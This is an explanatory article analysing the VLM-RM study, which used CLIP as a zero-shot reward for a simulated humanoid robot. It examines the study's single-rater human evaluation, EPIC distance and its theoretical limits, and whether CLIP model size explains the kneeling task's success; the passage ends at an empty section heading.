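# Model size and human evaluation in the VLM-RM study by Juan Rocamonde and colleagues

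## How the study turned CLIP into a reward for a simulated robot

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward to mark good behaviour. People usually supply that reward by writing a formula or collecting human judgements, and both take work. In October 2023, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues asked in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* whether an existing vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together, could supply the reward instead. They used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a sentence, as the only source of reward for a simulated humanoid robot. They call a VLM used this way a VLM-RM, where RM stands for reward model.

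Ethan Perez of Anthropic proposed the project and David Lindner of ETH Zurich led it. Juan Rocamonde, at the research organisation FAR AI, built the experimental infrastructure, ran most of the experiments, analysed the results and wrote large parts of the paper. Victoriano Montesinos of Vertebra wrote the parallel rendering and training code that made larger CLIP models practical, and carried out the human evaluations. Elvis Nava of the ETH AI Center advised on the design of the experiments, ran some of them and helped write the paper. Rocamonde and colleagues published it at ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

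### Where a reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a learner called an agent acts in an environment over a series of timesteps. At each timestep, the agent takes an action, the state of the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a trajectory, or one recorded attempt. Later rewards normally count for less. In the humanoid experiments, each timestep of delay multiplied a reward by 0.95, so a reward twenty timesteps away counted for about 36% of its full value.

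Only the reward carries any information about what the designer wants. For some tasks, a formula is easy to find. According to the documentation for *Humanoid Standup*, a training environment in the widely used Gymnasium library, the reward is mostly the height of the robot's torso, minus penalties for large joint forces and hard impacts. This works because a robot with a high torso is roughly one that is standing up. No single quantity indicates as well that a robot is sitting in a lotus position. Writing rewards by hand remains a burden. In *MARVL*, a paper on robotic manipulation, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe most dense rewards (those that give feedback throughout an attempt) as manually engineered.

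The alternative is a reward model, which supplies the score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that the reward in the standard set-up is a fixed part of the environment, while a reward model gives the designer much more control over the result but makes the system more complicated. Reward models are usually learned from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a neural network to the answers. The network then scored the agent's behaviour during training. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

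An hour is not long, so Rocamonde and colleagues' description of human feedback as "very expensive" needs some context. Scoring every timestep by hand would be impractical. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and at three seconds an image, one person would need more than 8,000 hours to score the ten million timesteps of one humanoid run. Learning a reward model from a sample of comparisons avoids most of that work. For their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues put five hours of labelling at about $36 and the computing at about $25. But each new behaviour requires new labelling, and harder tasks require more of it. For language models, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the expense of good preference data as a practical obstacle. With a VLM-RM, specifying the reward for a new behaviour takes only one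 new sentence.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion possible pairings of an image with a text, only 32,768 of them real. Training made the vectors in real pairs point in more similar directions and the vectors in the other pairings point in less similar ones.

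The measure of "same direction" is cosine similarity. To compute it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of each vector. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Rocamonde and colleagues' basic reward for a state s is exactly this number:

R(s) = (text vector · image vector) / (length of text vector × length of image vector)

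The text and image vectors in this example are invented, and they have only two entries, far fewer than real CLIP vectors, to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the text encoder turns "a humanoid robot kneeling" into (3, 4), a vector of length 5.

| Image of the robot | Image vector | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | (5, 0) | 15 / (5 × 5) | 0.60 |
| Crouching | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
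| Kneeling | (6, 8) | 50 / (5 × 10) | 1.00 |

The kneeling vector is twice as long as the sentence's, but this doesn't affect the reward, which depends only on direction. The middle row matters more for learning, because it shows that an agent gets a higher reward for crouching, before it kneels. If the reward stayed at 0.60 until both knees touched the floor, an agent that happened to crouch would have no indication that it was getting closer. Because the reward arrives at every timestep, an agent that kneels and stays down collects more than one that kneels briefly and falls over.

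Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP "zero-shot", that is, without any training to assess robots. Earlier attempts to get rewards from such models had mostly involved fine-tuning (extra training on data from the task) or elaborate procedures for extracting a score. The zero-shot approach assumes that an image which fits the caption better also shows a robot closer to performing the task, and this assumption could easily fail.

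### The training loop

For the humanoid, the procedure ran as follows.

1. Before training, the text encoder turns the task sentence into a vector. The sentence never changes, so once is enough.
2. The agent acts under its current policy. The program stores each transition (the state, the action and the state that followed) in a buffer of unscored experience.
3. When 3,200 transitions have accumulated, the image encoder turns rendered images of their states into vectors.
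4. The program computes the cosine similarity between each image vector and the sentence vector, attaches the result to the transition as its reward, and moves the transition to a second buffer of scored experience.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the scored buffer, and the cycle starts again from the second step.

The learning algorithm was Soft Actor-Critic (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which is designed for problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. It trains a policy, called the "actor", alongside a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. Its objective combines the reward with a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions, which keeps the agent exploring instead of settling on the first rewarding behavior it finds. The algorithm can also learn repeatedly from stored experience. This saves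 computation when the reward comes from a large neural network like CLIP, which needs to score each image only once, however often the algorithm reuses it.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the simulated robot with a standard implementation of a reinforcement learning algorithm, except that they replaced the environment's reward with CLIP's.

The rule for ending an attempt can also give the agent information about the task. Before the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues tried their method on two classic control problems, including CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The usual version ends an attempt when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward, even a constant one, would teach the agent to balance the pole, because it collects more reward in a longer attempt. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the rule, as Christiano and colleagues had done with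 similar rules in their own environments for the same reason.

### Goal-baseline regularization

An image vector reflects everything in the picture, including the floor, the lighting and the colour of the robot. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second sentence to describe the scene without the task. For the humanoid this baseline sentence was "a humanoid robot". Let g be the vector of the task sentence, b that of the baseline sentence and s that of the image, all scaled to length 1, and let L be the straight line through b and g. The corrected reward is

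R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on L closest to s, the double bars denote length, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the correction. The direction from b to g stands for the change from "a robot" to "a robot kneeling". Moving s towards the line discards whatever in the image has nothing to do with that change.

When α = 0, the projection term vanishes and the reward is 1 − ½‖s − g‖². Since s and g both have length 1, ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2(s · g), so the reward is again the cosine similarity, s · g.

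Adding a third coordinate to the toy example shows the effect of other values of α. Let g = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = (1, 0, 0), with the third entry representing some feature of the background. An image of a kneeling robot without that feature has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and scores 1 at any α. If the same pose appears in front of a distracting background, the vector becomes (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) and plain cosine similarity falls to 0.80. The score is about 0.95 at α = 0.5 and 0.996 at α = 1.

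Full projection (α = 1) may discard relevant details of a pose, because two short sentences may not capture them all. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tuned α and found most intermediate values better than either extreme. Their main humanoid results still use α = 0, so those agents learned from cosine similarity with a single sentence, without the baseline sentence.

### The humanoid and its eight tasks

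The robot exists only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. It has a torso, two arms and two legs. Each action consists of 17 numbers, one for the turning force at each joint, according to *Humanoid*, Gymnasium's documentation for this environment. Rocamonde and colleagues changed the colours and camera position to suit CLIP, then set eight tasks.

| Task | Sentence given to CLIP |
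|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" |
| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" |
| Doing splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" |
| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" |
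| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" |

These were the first sentences Rocamonde and colleagues tried. They later tested other wordings for the three tasks that failed, with little improvement. All eight tasks are poses because CLIP scores one still image at a time, so the reward can describe a position but not a movement such as a backflip. The researchers suggest models that encode video could remove this limit.

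Each training run lasted 10 million timesteps, divided into 100,000 episodes of 100 steps. At Gymnasium's default timing of 0.015 seconds per step, an episode lasts 1.5 seconds of simulated time, so the robot has to reach the pose quickly to spend most of the episode in it. Rocamonde and colleagues tuned the algorithm's settings in preliminary experiments on kneeling, then used the same settings for every humanoid task. "Zero-shot" therefore describes only CLIP, which they left unchanged.

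During each run, the program saved a copy of the policy, known as a checkpoint, every 128,000 steps, or about 78 times. For each of the eight tasks, Rocamonde and colleagues trained with four random seeds (different random starting conditions) and evaluated the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. This choice needed no human labels, so someone using the method in practice could make it too. However, each task's result describes the best of roughly 300 saved policies by CLIP's own measure, so the results are weak evidence of how often a single run would turn out well.

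It is hard to check whether that best policy actually kneels. CartPole has a ground-truth reward, one known to express the task correctly, so Rocamonde and colleagues could compare the agent's behaviour with it. For the humanoid, they name only one task with a built-in reward, standing up, and say the environment scores it by the height of the robot's centre of mass. Gymnasium's documentation instead lists a reward for walking forward without falling, and gives the height-based reward to a separate stand-up environment. Kneeling, the splits, the lotus position and the other tasks had no ready-made reward, and the purpose of using CLIP was to avoid writing one by hand.

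The CLIP reward also could not show whether the robot had done the task. Training raises the reward whether or not the robot learns the task, and a high value shows only that the agent has found positions whose images match the sentence according to CLIP. As in the toy example, a robot hovering in a half-crouch might score nearly as well as one with both knees on the floor, so a person had to watch the robot to tell the two apart.

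## How success was measured: one human rater and EPIC distance

Rocamonde and colleagues used human judgement to evaluate both the trained humanoid and the reward it was trained on. One author watched recordings of the humanoid and judged how long it held each pose. To evaluate the reward, an author labelled still images as showing the goal or not, and the team compared those labels with CLIP's scores using a measure called EPIC distance.

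### Rating the trajectories

For each task, a single rater sorted 100 trajectories from the selected checkpoint into five buckets: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 successful timesteps out of 100. A trajectory passed if the robot performed the task for at least half of the timesteps, and the success rate is the share that passed.

The rater followed written criteria. For the kneeling task, the robot had to be "kneeling with both knees touching the floor" and could not be "losing balance nor kneeling in the air".

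| Task | What the rater had to see | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | Seated, knees on the floor and facing out, feet facing in | 100% |
| Standing up | Standing without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
| Doing splits | On the floor with the legs stretched out sideways | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Standing with both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
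| Standing on one leg | Standing in balance with only one leg touching the floor | 0% |
| Arms crossed | Standing with the arms crossed; hands that merely touch do not count | 0% |

If the ratings are right, a policy that passed in all 100 trajectories very likely has a true success rate above 97%. For hands on hips, the true rate is plausibly between about 54% and 73%. These ranges apply only to the one checkpoint selected from the four seeds for each task. The test is also short, since half an episode lasts three-quarters of a second. A robot that knelt steadily for the whole episode and fell over a moment later would still pass.

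The rater, Montesinos, helped build the method and so was not independent. There was only one rater, so nobody can calculate how often two people would have agreed. Rocamonde and colleagues also describe no blinding, so the rater may have known which version of the method produced each recording. This matters more when the same protocol compares versions of the method than it does for the eight tasks, where the rater had to know the task anyway. For example, the kneeling success rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% with the new colours and a new camera position. A slightly more lenient rater could turn 91% into 100%, but leniency probably doesn't explain the jump from 36% to 91%.

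The rule for passing also varies within the paper. In the main text, a trajectory passes if it has at least 50 successful steps, but in an appendix caption only values above 50 pass. With five buckets, this difference decides whether the whole middle bucket passes. The buckets are also coarse, so if the rater rounded to the nearest one, a trajectory with 40 successful steps would land in the middle bucket and pass under the main text's rule.

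Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They call their protocol "very basic" and say that it "might be biased", and on the project page they add that numbers based on human labels "might be misleading". They also published videos of the agents for readers to judge. The videos are a good check on the extreme results, because a viewer can see whether a robot is kneeling, but a poor check on a figure like 64%, which depends on all 100 trajectories. A second rater would have helped there and would have needed little time, since the 800 trajectories behind the table amount to 20 minutes of footage at normal speed.

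Even a perfect rater could not have separated the quality of the reward from the success of the training. If a robot never crosses its arms, the reward may have favoured the wrong pose, or the robot may have failed to learn from a good reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues raised this objection to judging rewards by the policies they produce in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), and proposed EPIC distance to compare rewards directly.

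### How EPIC distance works

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures how far two reward functions differ on a scale from 0 to 1, without training an agent on either. In one test by Gleave and colleagues, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took more than four hours.

Reward functions are hard to compare directly because two of them can give different numbers and still have the same best policy. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount (0.95 for the humanoid) and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a long trajectory, the added terms cancel except for one that depends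 on the starting state, which the agent does not choose.

EPIC therefore begins by converting each reward function R into a standard form, the canonically shaped reward:

standard form = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm

Here a is the action, M(x) is the average reward for moving from state x to a randomly chosen state by a randomly chosen action, and m is the average of M(x) over randomly chosen states. Reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. Rescaling a reward by a positive number does not change ρ. The distance is then

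EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

EPIC distance ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exact opposites. Unrelated rewards (ρ = 0) have a distance of about 0.71, so a reward that far from the task's true reward is already useless as a guide to the task.

For the humanoid, the conversion to standard form turns out not to matter. Both rewards depend only on the state in which the robot arrives: CLIP scores an image of that state, and the human label is 1 for a goal state and 0 for any other. Since the starting state makes no difference to the reward, M(x) equals m for every state x. As Rocamonde and colleagues show, the formula then shrinks:

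standard form = R(s′) + γm − m − γm = R(s′) − m

The two terms containing γ cancel, leaving the original reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant does not change a correlation, so ρ is the correlation between CLIP's scores and the human labels.

Since the labels are all 0 or 1, ρ also has a simple form. Let p be the share of goal states in the sample, and σ the standard deviation of CLIP's scores across the whole sample. Then

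ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean score of goal states − mean score of other states) / σ

If half the states are goal states and their mean score is one standard deviation higher than that of the others, then ρ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the EPIC distance is √0.25 = 0.5. If the two means are equal, ρ is 0 and the distance is 0.71. A distance of 0 requires a gap of two standard deviations.

The result depends on the mix of images as well as on CLIP. If goal states make up a tenth of the sample instead of half, the same gap of one standard deviation gives ρ = 0.3 and an EPIC distance of 0.59. Distances are therefore easiest to compare when they come from the same images. By the formula above, the correlation is at most half the gap between the two means in standard deviations, though one caption in the paper describes that gap as the correlation.

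### Where the labelled images came from

Rocamonde and colleagues built the image set from the training run in which the largest CLIP model gave its highest reward. They collected trajectories from every checkpoint of that run and pooled the images from all timesteps. One of the authors again labelled the images, using the same written criteria as for the recordings. The team could then score any CLIP model against these labels without further training or human work.

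Using every checkpoint was a sensible choice. Gleave and colleagues recommend a sample that covers all plausible transitions, and they found that recordings of an expert policy alone were too narrow. A run's early checkpoints should add plenty of failed attempts. (Elsewhere in their appendix, Rocamonde and colleagues describe the sample as coming from a "pre-trained expert policy", which would be narrower if it meant only the final one.)

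Still, all the images come from one agent's training with one CLIP model. An agent trained with a different model might discover an odd pose that its model scores very highly. If the first agent never took that pose, the images won't include it, and the second model's EPIC distance will look better than it should. The sample may also favour the largest model, because that model's reward steered the robot towards the poses in it.

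### Does the correlation settle how good the policy is?

Rocamonde and colleagues write that, for goal-based tasks, the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward "depends entirely on the Pearson correlation" (ρ) between that reward and the true one. This is wrong, as a small example shows.

Take 100 equally common states, 50 of them goal states. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to each goal state, 0 to 49 of the others, and 1.2 to the last one. (Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, but dividing all the rewards by two would change neither the correlation nor the best policy.)

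- The mean reward is 1 for goal states and 1.2 / 50 = 0.024 for the others, a gap of 0.976.
- The standard deviation of all 100 rewards is about 0.502.
- So ρ = 0.5 × 0.976 / 0.502 ≈ 0.97, and EPIC ≈ 0.12.

By this measure the reward model is very good. Yet an agent that can reach the last state and stay there earns 1.2 per step, against 1 for performing the task. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying there forever is worth 24, while performing the task forever is worth 20. The best policy under this reward therefore never performs the task, except perhaps on the way to the wrong state. If the agent cannot reach that state, the same reward with the same ρ produces a perfect policy. One bad state in a hundred barely changes the correlation, which summarises the whole sample, but it can change the best policy because an agent looks for the highest reward it can get.

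The claim fails in the other direction too. In the invented example from the previous section, standing scored 0.60, crouching 0.96 and kneeling 1.00. In a sample with equal numbers of the three poses, ρ is about 0.58 and EPIC about 0.46, far worse than 0.12. But an agent that can hold any of the three poses still does best by kneeling. The high score for crouching helps the agent find its way to the goal, but it also lowers the correlation.

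Gleave and colleagues had already tested the limits of their measure with a reward like the one that has the bad state. In their maze task, an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on a random policy's movements and 0.00005 when measured on an expert's. Agents trained on Mirage nevertheless had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward.

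The problem became clear when Gleave and colleagues used a broader sample, mixing random and expert actions so that the agent often got past the wall and then strayed from the goal. The distance rose to 0.397. EPIC ranked the four reward models they had learned from data the same way on all three samples. The two models with distances of 0.1 or less produced near-expert policies, while the two with distances of 0.4 or more produced poor ones. So EPIC can be a good guide to performance when the sample includes the states that a trained agent would seek out, but finding those states may require training the agent.

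### What the theorems guarantee

Gleave and colleagues also proved a guarantee about regret, the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the reward model. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, they showed that

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R₁‖ × EPIC / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K describes how well the sample covers the behaviour of the two best policies. If either policy makes some transition 100 times as often as it occurs in the sample, K must be at least 100. They proved a similar result for continuous environments. The regret goes to 0 as the EPIC distance goes to 0 with everything else fixed.

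This is consistent with the example of the bad state, because the bound there is very loose. The bad state makes up a hundredth of the sample and the agent spends nearly all its time in it, so K is at least 100. If ‖R₁‖ is the root mean square of the true reward, about 0.71, the bound is roughly 2,700, while the worst possible loss is 20. With that K, the EPIC distance would have to fall below about 0.0009 for the bound to rule out complete failure.

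Better coverage would not make the guarantee useful for the humanoid. If half the sample is goal states and the ideal agent spends all its time in them, K is at least 2, and the bound rules out complete failure only when the EPIC distance is below about 0.04. Rocamonde and colleagues' distances for kneeling are several times larger.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, raised a more basic objection. They call a distance "sound" if it limits regret as a share of what is at stake, meaning the gap in return between the best and worst policies available. In symbols, there must be a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

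J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance(R₁, R₂)

where J₁ is a policy's expected return under the true reward. They proved that EPIC is not sound in any environment.

Their proof starts with a reward function and its opposite, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. It then makes both rewards tiny and adds to each a large, nearly identical component that doesn't affect how policies rank. In a deterministic environment, this component can consist of rewards for transitions that never happen, such as a robot going from flat on its back to upright in a single timestep. EPIC as Skalse and colleagues define it includes such transitions in the correlation. The large shared rewards outweigh the tiny opposed ones, so ρ approaches 1 and the distance approaches 0. But the agent encounters only possible transitions, and the two rewards are still opposites on those.

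Both theorems hold because Gleave and colleagues bound the absolute size of the loss, while soundness bounds the loss as a share of the most the agent could lose. Gleave and colleagues' bound contains ‖R₁‖, which the added component keeps large however small the rewards that affect the agent become. The loss is tiny in absolute terms, as the bound requires, but it is also everything the agent could have lost, which soundness rules out when the distance is close to 0. Skalse and colleagues argue that the share matters in practice, since the absolute size of a loss depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward. Adam Gleave, the first author of the EPIC paper, also co-wrote *STARC*.

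For kneeling, this objection matters less than the problem of coverage. The images show states that the simulated robot reached, and the labels give a full point for every goal state. If the robot can either kneel the whole time or never kneel, the gap between the best and worst policies is about as large as possible, and the two ways of measuring the loss nearly agree. A rare, highly scored pose missing from the images would still go undetected.

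These theorems concern the worst case, and EPIC does better on average. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret. For a comparable distance from their own STARC family, which is sound, the correlation was 0.856. Rocamonde and colleagues report that EPIC distance to the human labels "correlates well" with how the trained policy performs, though for the humanoid they support this with four CLIP models on one task, kneeling.

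## What changed as the CLIP model grew

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling experiment with four CLIP models to test whether larger ones make better reward models. They measured the EPIC distance between each model's scores and the human labels, and trained humanoids on each model's reward with two random seeds. The distance fell steadily as the models grew. The success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest.

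### The four models and the two results

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Pairs seen in training | Kneeling success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 102 million | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13 billion | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | LAION-2B | 32 billion | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 986 million | LAION-2B | 32 billion | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2.5 billion | LAION-2B | 39 billion | 100% |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and these counts cover both the image and text encoders. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) gives the count for RN50, and *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) gives the counts for the next two models. *EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) lists the size of the largest model and the training data for the three ViT models. "Pairs seen" includes repeats because Radford and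 colleagues went through their 400 million pairs 32 times.

Rocamonde and colleagues name LAION-5B as the training set for the ViT models. The training set can also be called LAION-2B, which is the English subset of LAION-5B and contains 2.32 billion image-text pairs, according to the supplement to *Reproducible Scaling Laws* (2023).

On the team's plot, the EPIC distance drops from roughly 0.6 for RN50 to roughly 0.4 for ViT-bigG-14. They describe the trend as close to log-linear, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the distance by about the same amount, which is roughly 0.14 given those approximate endpoints. The correlation with the human labels rises from about 0.28 to about 0.68, so even the largest model separated kneeling from other poses imperfectly. A straight line would put ViT-H-14 near 0.46. The last step, from ViT-H-14 to ViT-bigG-14, would then account for less than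 a third of the total drop, although success went from 0% to 100% in that step.

Goal-baseline regularization, an optional correction that uses a second, neutral sentence, lowered the distance at every model size and helped the small models most. Small models had more room to improve, and their image vectors may contain more information unrelated to the pose. The team reports only one success rate per model, so it is unclear whether the correction would have made kneeling learnable with a smaller model.

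Rocamonde and colleagues tried the correction on the three tasks that had failed in the main experiment. A strength of 0.2 gave about the same results as no correction, and higher values made performance worse. They suggest that the correction may help small models more than large ones, or that it improved the reward too little to change what the agents did.

### How a gradual improvement can change behaviour suddenly

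An agent seeks out the highest-scoring states, so a slight change in how those states rank can change where it ends up, even if the EPIC distance stays almost the same.

In an invented example, four reward models each give 0 for standing and 0.50 for kneeling, and differ only in their score for crouching. The sample contains equal numbers of the three poses.

| Invented model | Score for crouching | EPIC distance | Pose with the highest reward |
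|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.64 | Crouching |
| B | 0.65 | 0.59 | Crouching |
| C | 0.55 | 0.54 | Crouching |
| D | 0.45 | 0.46 | Kneeling |

An agent that can hold any of these poses always settles into kneeling under D and never under A, B or C. The crouching score falls by 0.10 at every step, and the distance between C and D doesn't stand out, so one could not predict from the distances alone where the behaviour would change.

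Something like this may have happened with kneeling, but the agents could also have failed for a different reason. A reader commented on the team's forum post, *VLM-RM: Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, that the robots usually fall over after reaching the pose. One of the researchers replied that this had more to do with the training than with the reward, because a policy that stayed in position would have earned more, and the CLIP reward typically dropped when the robot fell. Starting with short episodes and lengthening them made the robots fall less, but the team left this out of the final experiments because they wanted to show that standard algorithms were enough.

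A smaller model might likewise have scored kneeling highest and still given the agent too little guidance on the way there.

To distinguish the two explanations, the team could have compared the reward per timestep earned by the agent trained with ViT-H-14 with ViT-H-14's average score for the images labelled as kneeling. If the agent's reward was higher, ViT-H-14 scored the wrong pose above kneeling. If it was lower, the agent missed a pose that would have earned more, and the training was at least partly at fault. The team had the labelled images and the rewards, but they don't report this comparison.

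### Did the pass rule create the jump?

Rocamonde and colleagues call the change between the two largest models a "sharp phase transition". They say large models often combine smooth improvement with unpredictable success, and cite *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues.

A scoring rule can also produce a jump in the success rate by itself. Suppose the agents trained with the four models knelt for 10, 20, 40 and 60 of the 100 timesteps in every trajectory. Kneeling time would rise gradually, but with a pass mark of 50 timesteps, the success rates would be 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%.

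The pass rule may have exaggerated the jump, but it is unlikely to have created it. The raw ratings came in steps of 25 timesteps. If a rating of 50 counted as a pass, every trajectory from ViT-H-14's agent got 25 or less and every one from ViT-bigG-14's got 50 or more. If a pass required more than 50, ViT-H-14's trajectories got at most 50 and ViT-bigG-14's at least 75. Either way, the two sets of ratings do not overlap, and their averages differ by at least 25 timesteps. The difference was probably much larger, since the team call it "stark" in describing the raw ratings.

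However, the raw ratings also have a threshold. A timestep counts only if both knees touch the floor, so a robot with its knees just above the floor gets the same zero as one standing upright. As the models grew, the agents could have crouched lower and lower without any effect on the ratings. The simulator tracks the position of every body part, so average knee height would have been an easy check. Rocamonde and colleagues show videos of the agents for all four models on the project page, where viewers can look for partial progress.

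The model size at which success jumps is also uncertain, because the team tested nothing between 986 million and 2.5 billion parameters. Success might have risen gradually across that range. The team could have tested ViT-g-14, an existing model with 1.37 billion parameters that was also trained on LAION-2B.

Two seeds per model are a small sample too. If a single run with ViT-H-14 had an even chance of success, both runs would fail a quarter of the time. The hundred trajectories show how consistent a trained policy is, but they give little evidence of how often training produces a good one.

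If both runs with ViT-bigG-14, the largest model, succeeded and the other six runs failed, that would be reasonable evidence that it was better than the smaller models as a group. If the choice of model made no difference, the probability that both successes would come from ViT-bigG-14 would be 1 in 28. In a comparison with ViT-H-14 alone, with two runs each, the probability would be 1 in 6.

### Was size the cause?

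RN50 differs from the other three models in architecture and training data as well as size. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the picture. The other three use vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches (14 pixels wide here) and relate the patches to one another. RN50 was also trained on a different data set, with fewer than half as many image-text pairs.

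These differences make the smooth trend harder to interpret. A model of ViT-L-14's design needs almost ten times as much computation as RN50 to process one image-text pair, according to the operation counts in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*. ViT-L-14 was also trained on 2.5 times as many pairs, so its training took roughly 24 times the computation for only about four times the parameters. From ViT-L-14 to ViT-bigG-14, parameters grew about sixfold and computation perhaps sevenfold. A trend that is straight when plotted against parameters will therefore bend when plotted against computation. The caption of the team's plot describes a trend in "training compute", but the horizontal axis shows parameters.

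The training data may matter too. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) compared CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data with others trained on LAION. With additional training compute, the OpenAI models improved more at classifying images, while the LAION models improved more at finding the image that matches a caption. Nobody knows whether scoring a kneeling robot would scale more like the first task or the second, so the change of data between RN50 and ViT-L-14 could have steepened or flattened the trend.

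The jump in success came between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, which are much easier to compare because both were trained on LAION-2B with the same patch size and image resolution. The larger model processed about a fifth more image-text pairs during training, in batches twice as large, but the biggest difference is that it has 2.5 times as many parameters. Both of its encoders are larger, so the improvement could have come from better handling of the images, the sentence, or both.

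The training settings could have favoured one CLIP model over another. Rocamonde and colleagues tuned the settings on the kneeling task but do not say which model they used. If it was ViT-bigG-14, the smaller models were tested with settings chosen for a different reward. This could matter because Soft Actor-Critic adds a bonus for random actions to the reward. If a model's scores vary little between poses, the bonus can outweigh the differences unless the software adjusts its weight. EPIC distance would not reveal this problem because it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

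The labelled images came from the largest model's training run. This may exaggerate its lead in EPIC distance, but it would not explain why the distance also fell with size among the three smaller models.

### How far the claim extends

Rocamonde and colleagues write in their introduction that they could learn the tasks in their opening figure only with "the largest publicly available CLIP model". Those tasks are kneeling, raising the arms, sitting in the lotus position and doing the splits, but the size comparison covers only kneeling. When they announced the work, the researchers acknowledged that they had not explicitly tested the effect of size on other tasks, because human evaluation was expensive, though they expected similar results. A smaller model might be enough for an easier pose.

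Even for kneeling, the model size needed probably depends on the set-up. The success rate was only 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera, apparently with the same large model. Clearer images might have let a smaller model succeed too.

Larger CLIP models than ViT-bigG-14 were already public in October 2023. Sun and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released two of them seven months earlier, with 4.7 and 5.0 billion parameters. The 5.0-billion-parameter model classified 82.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, against 80.1% for ViT-bigG-14. The kneeling result therefore concerns the largest of the four models tested, which was about half the size of the largest available. If the trend in EPIC distance had continued, the 5.0-billion-parameter model would have reached about 0.36. The team could have checked this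 by using that model to score the existing labelled images.

A smaller model from the same release would have been an even better test of whether size was the cause. EVA-02-CLIP-L/14+ has 428 million parameters, the same as ViT-L-14, but Sun and colleagues started from stronger pretrained encoders, changed the training method and used larger images. It scored 80.4% on ImageNet, slightly above ViT-bigG-14, although ViT-bigG-14 was better at matching images with captions. If the robot had learned to kneel using rewards from this model, better training could have replaced a sixfold increase in size, whereas a failure would have strengthened the case for size.

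### A second comparison, without a human rater

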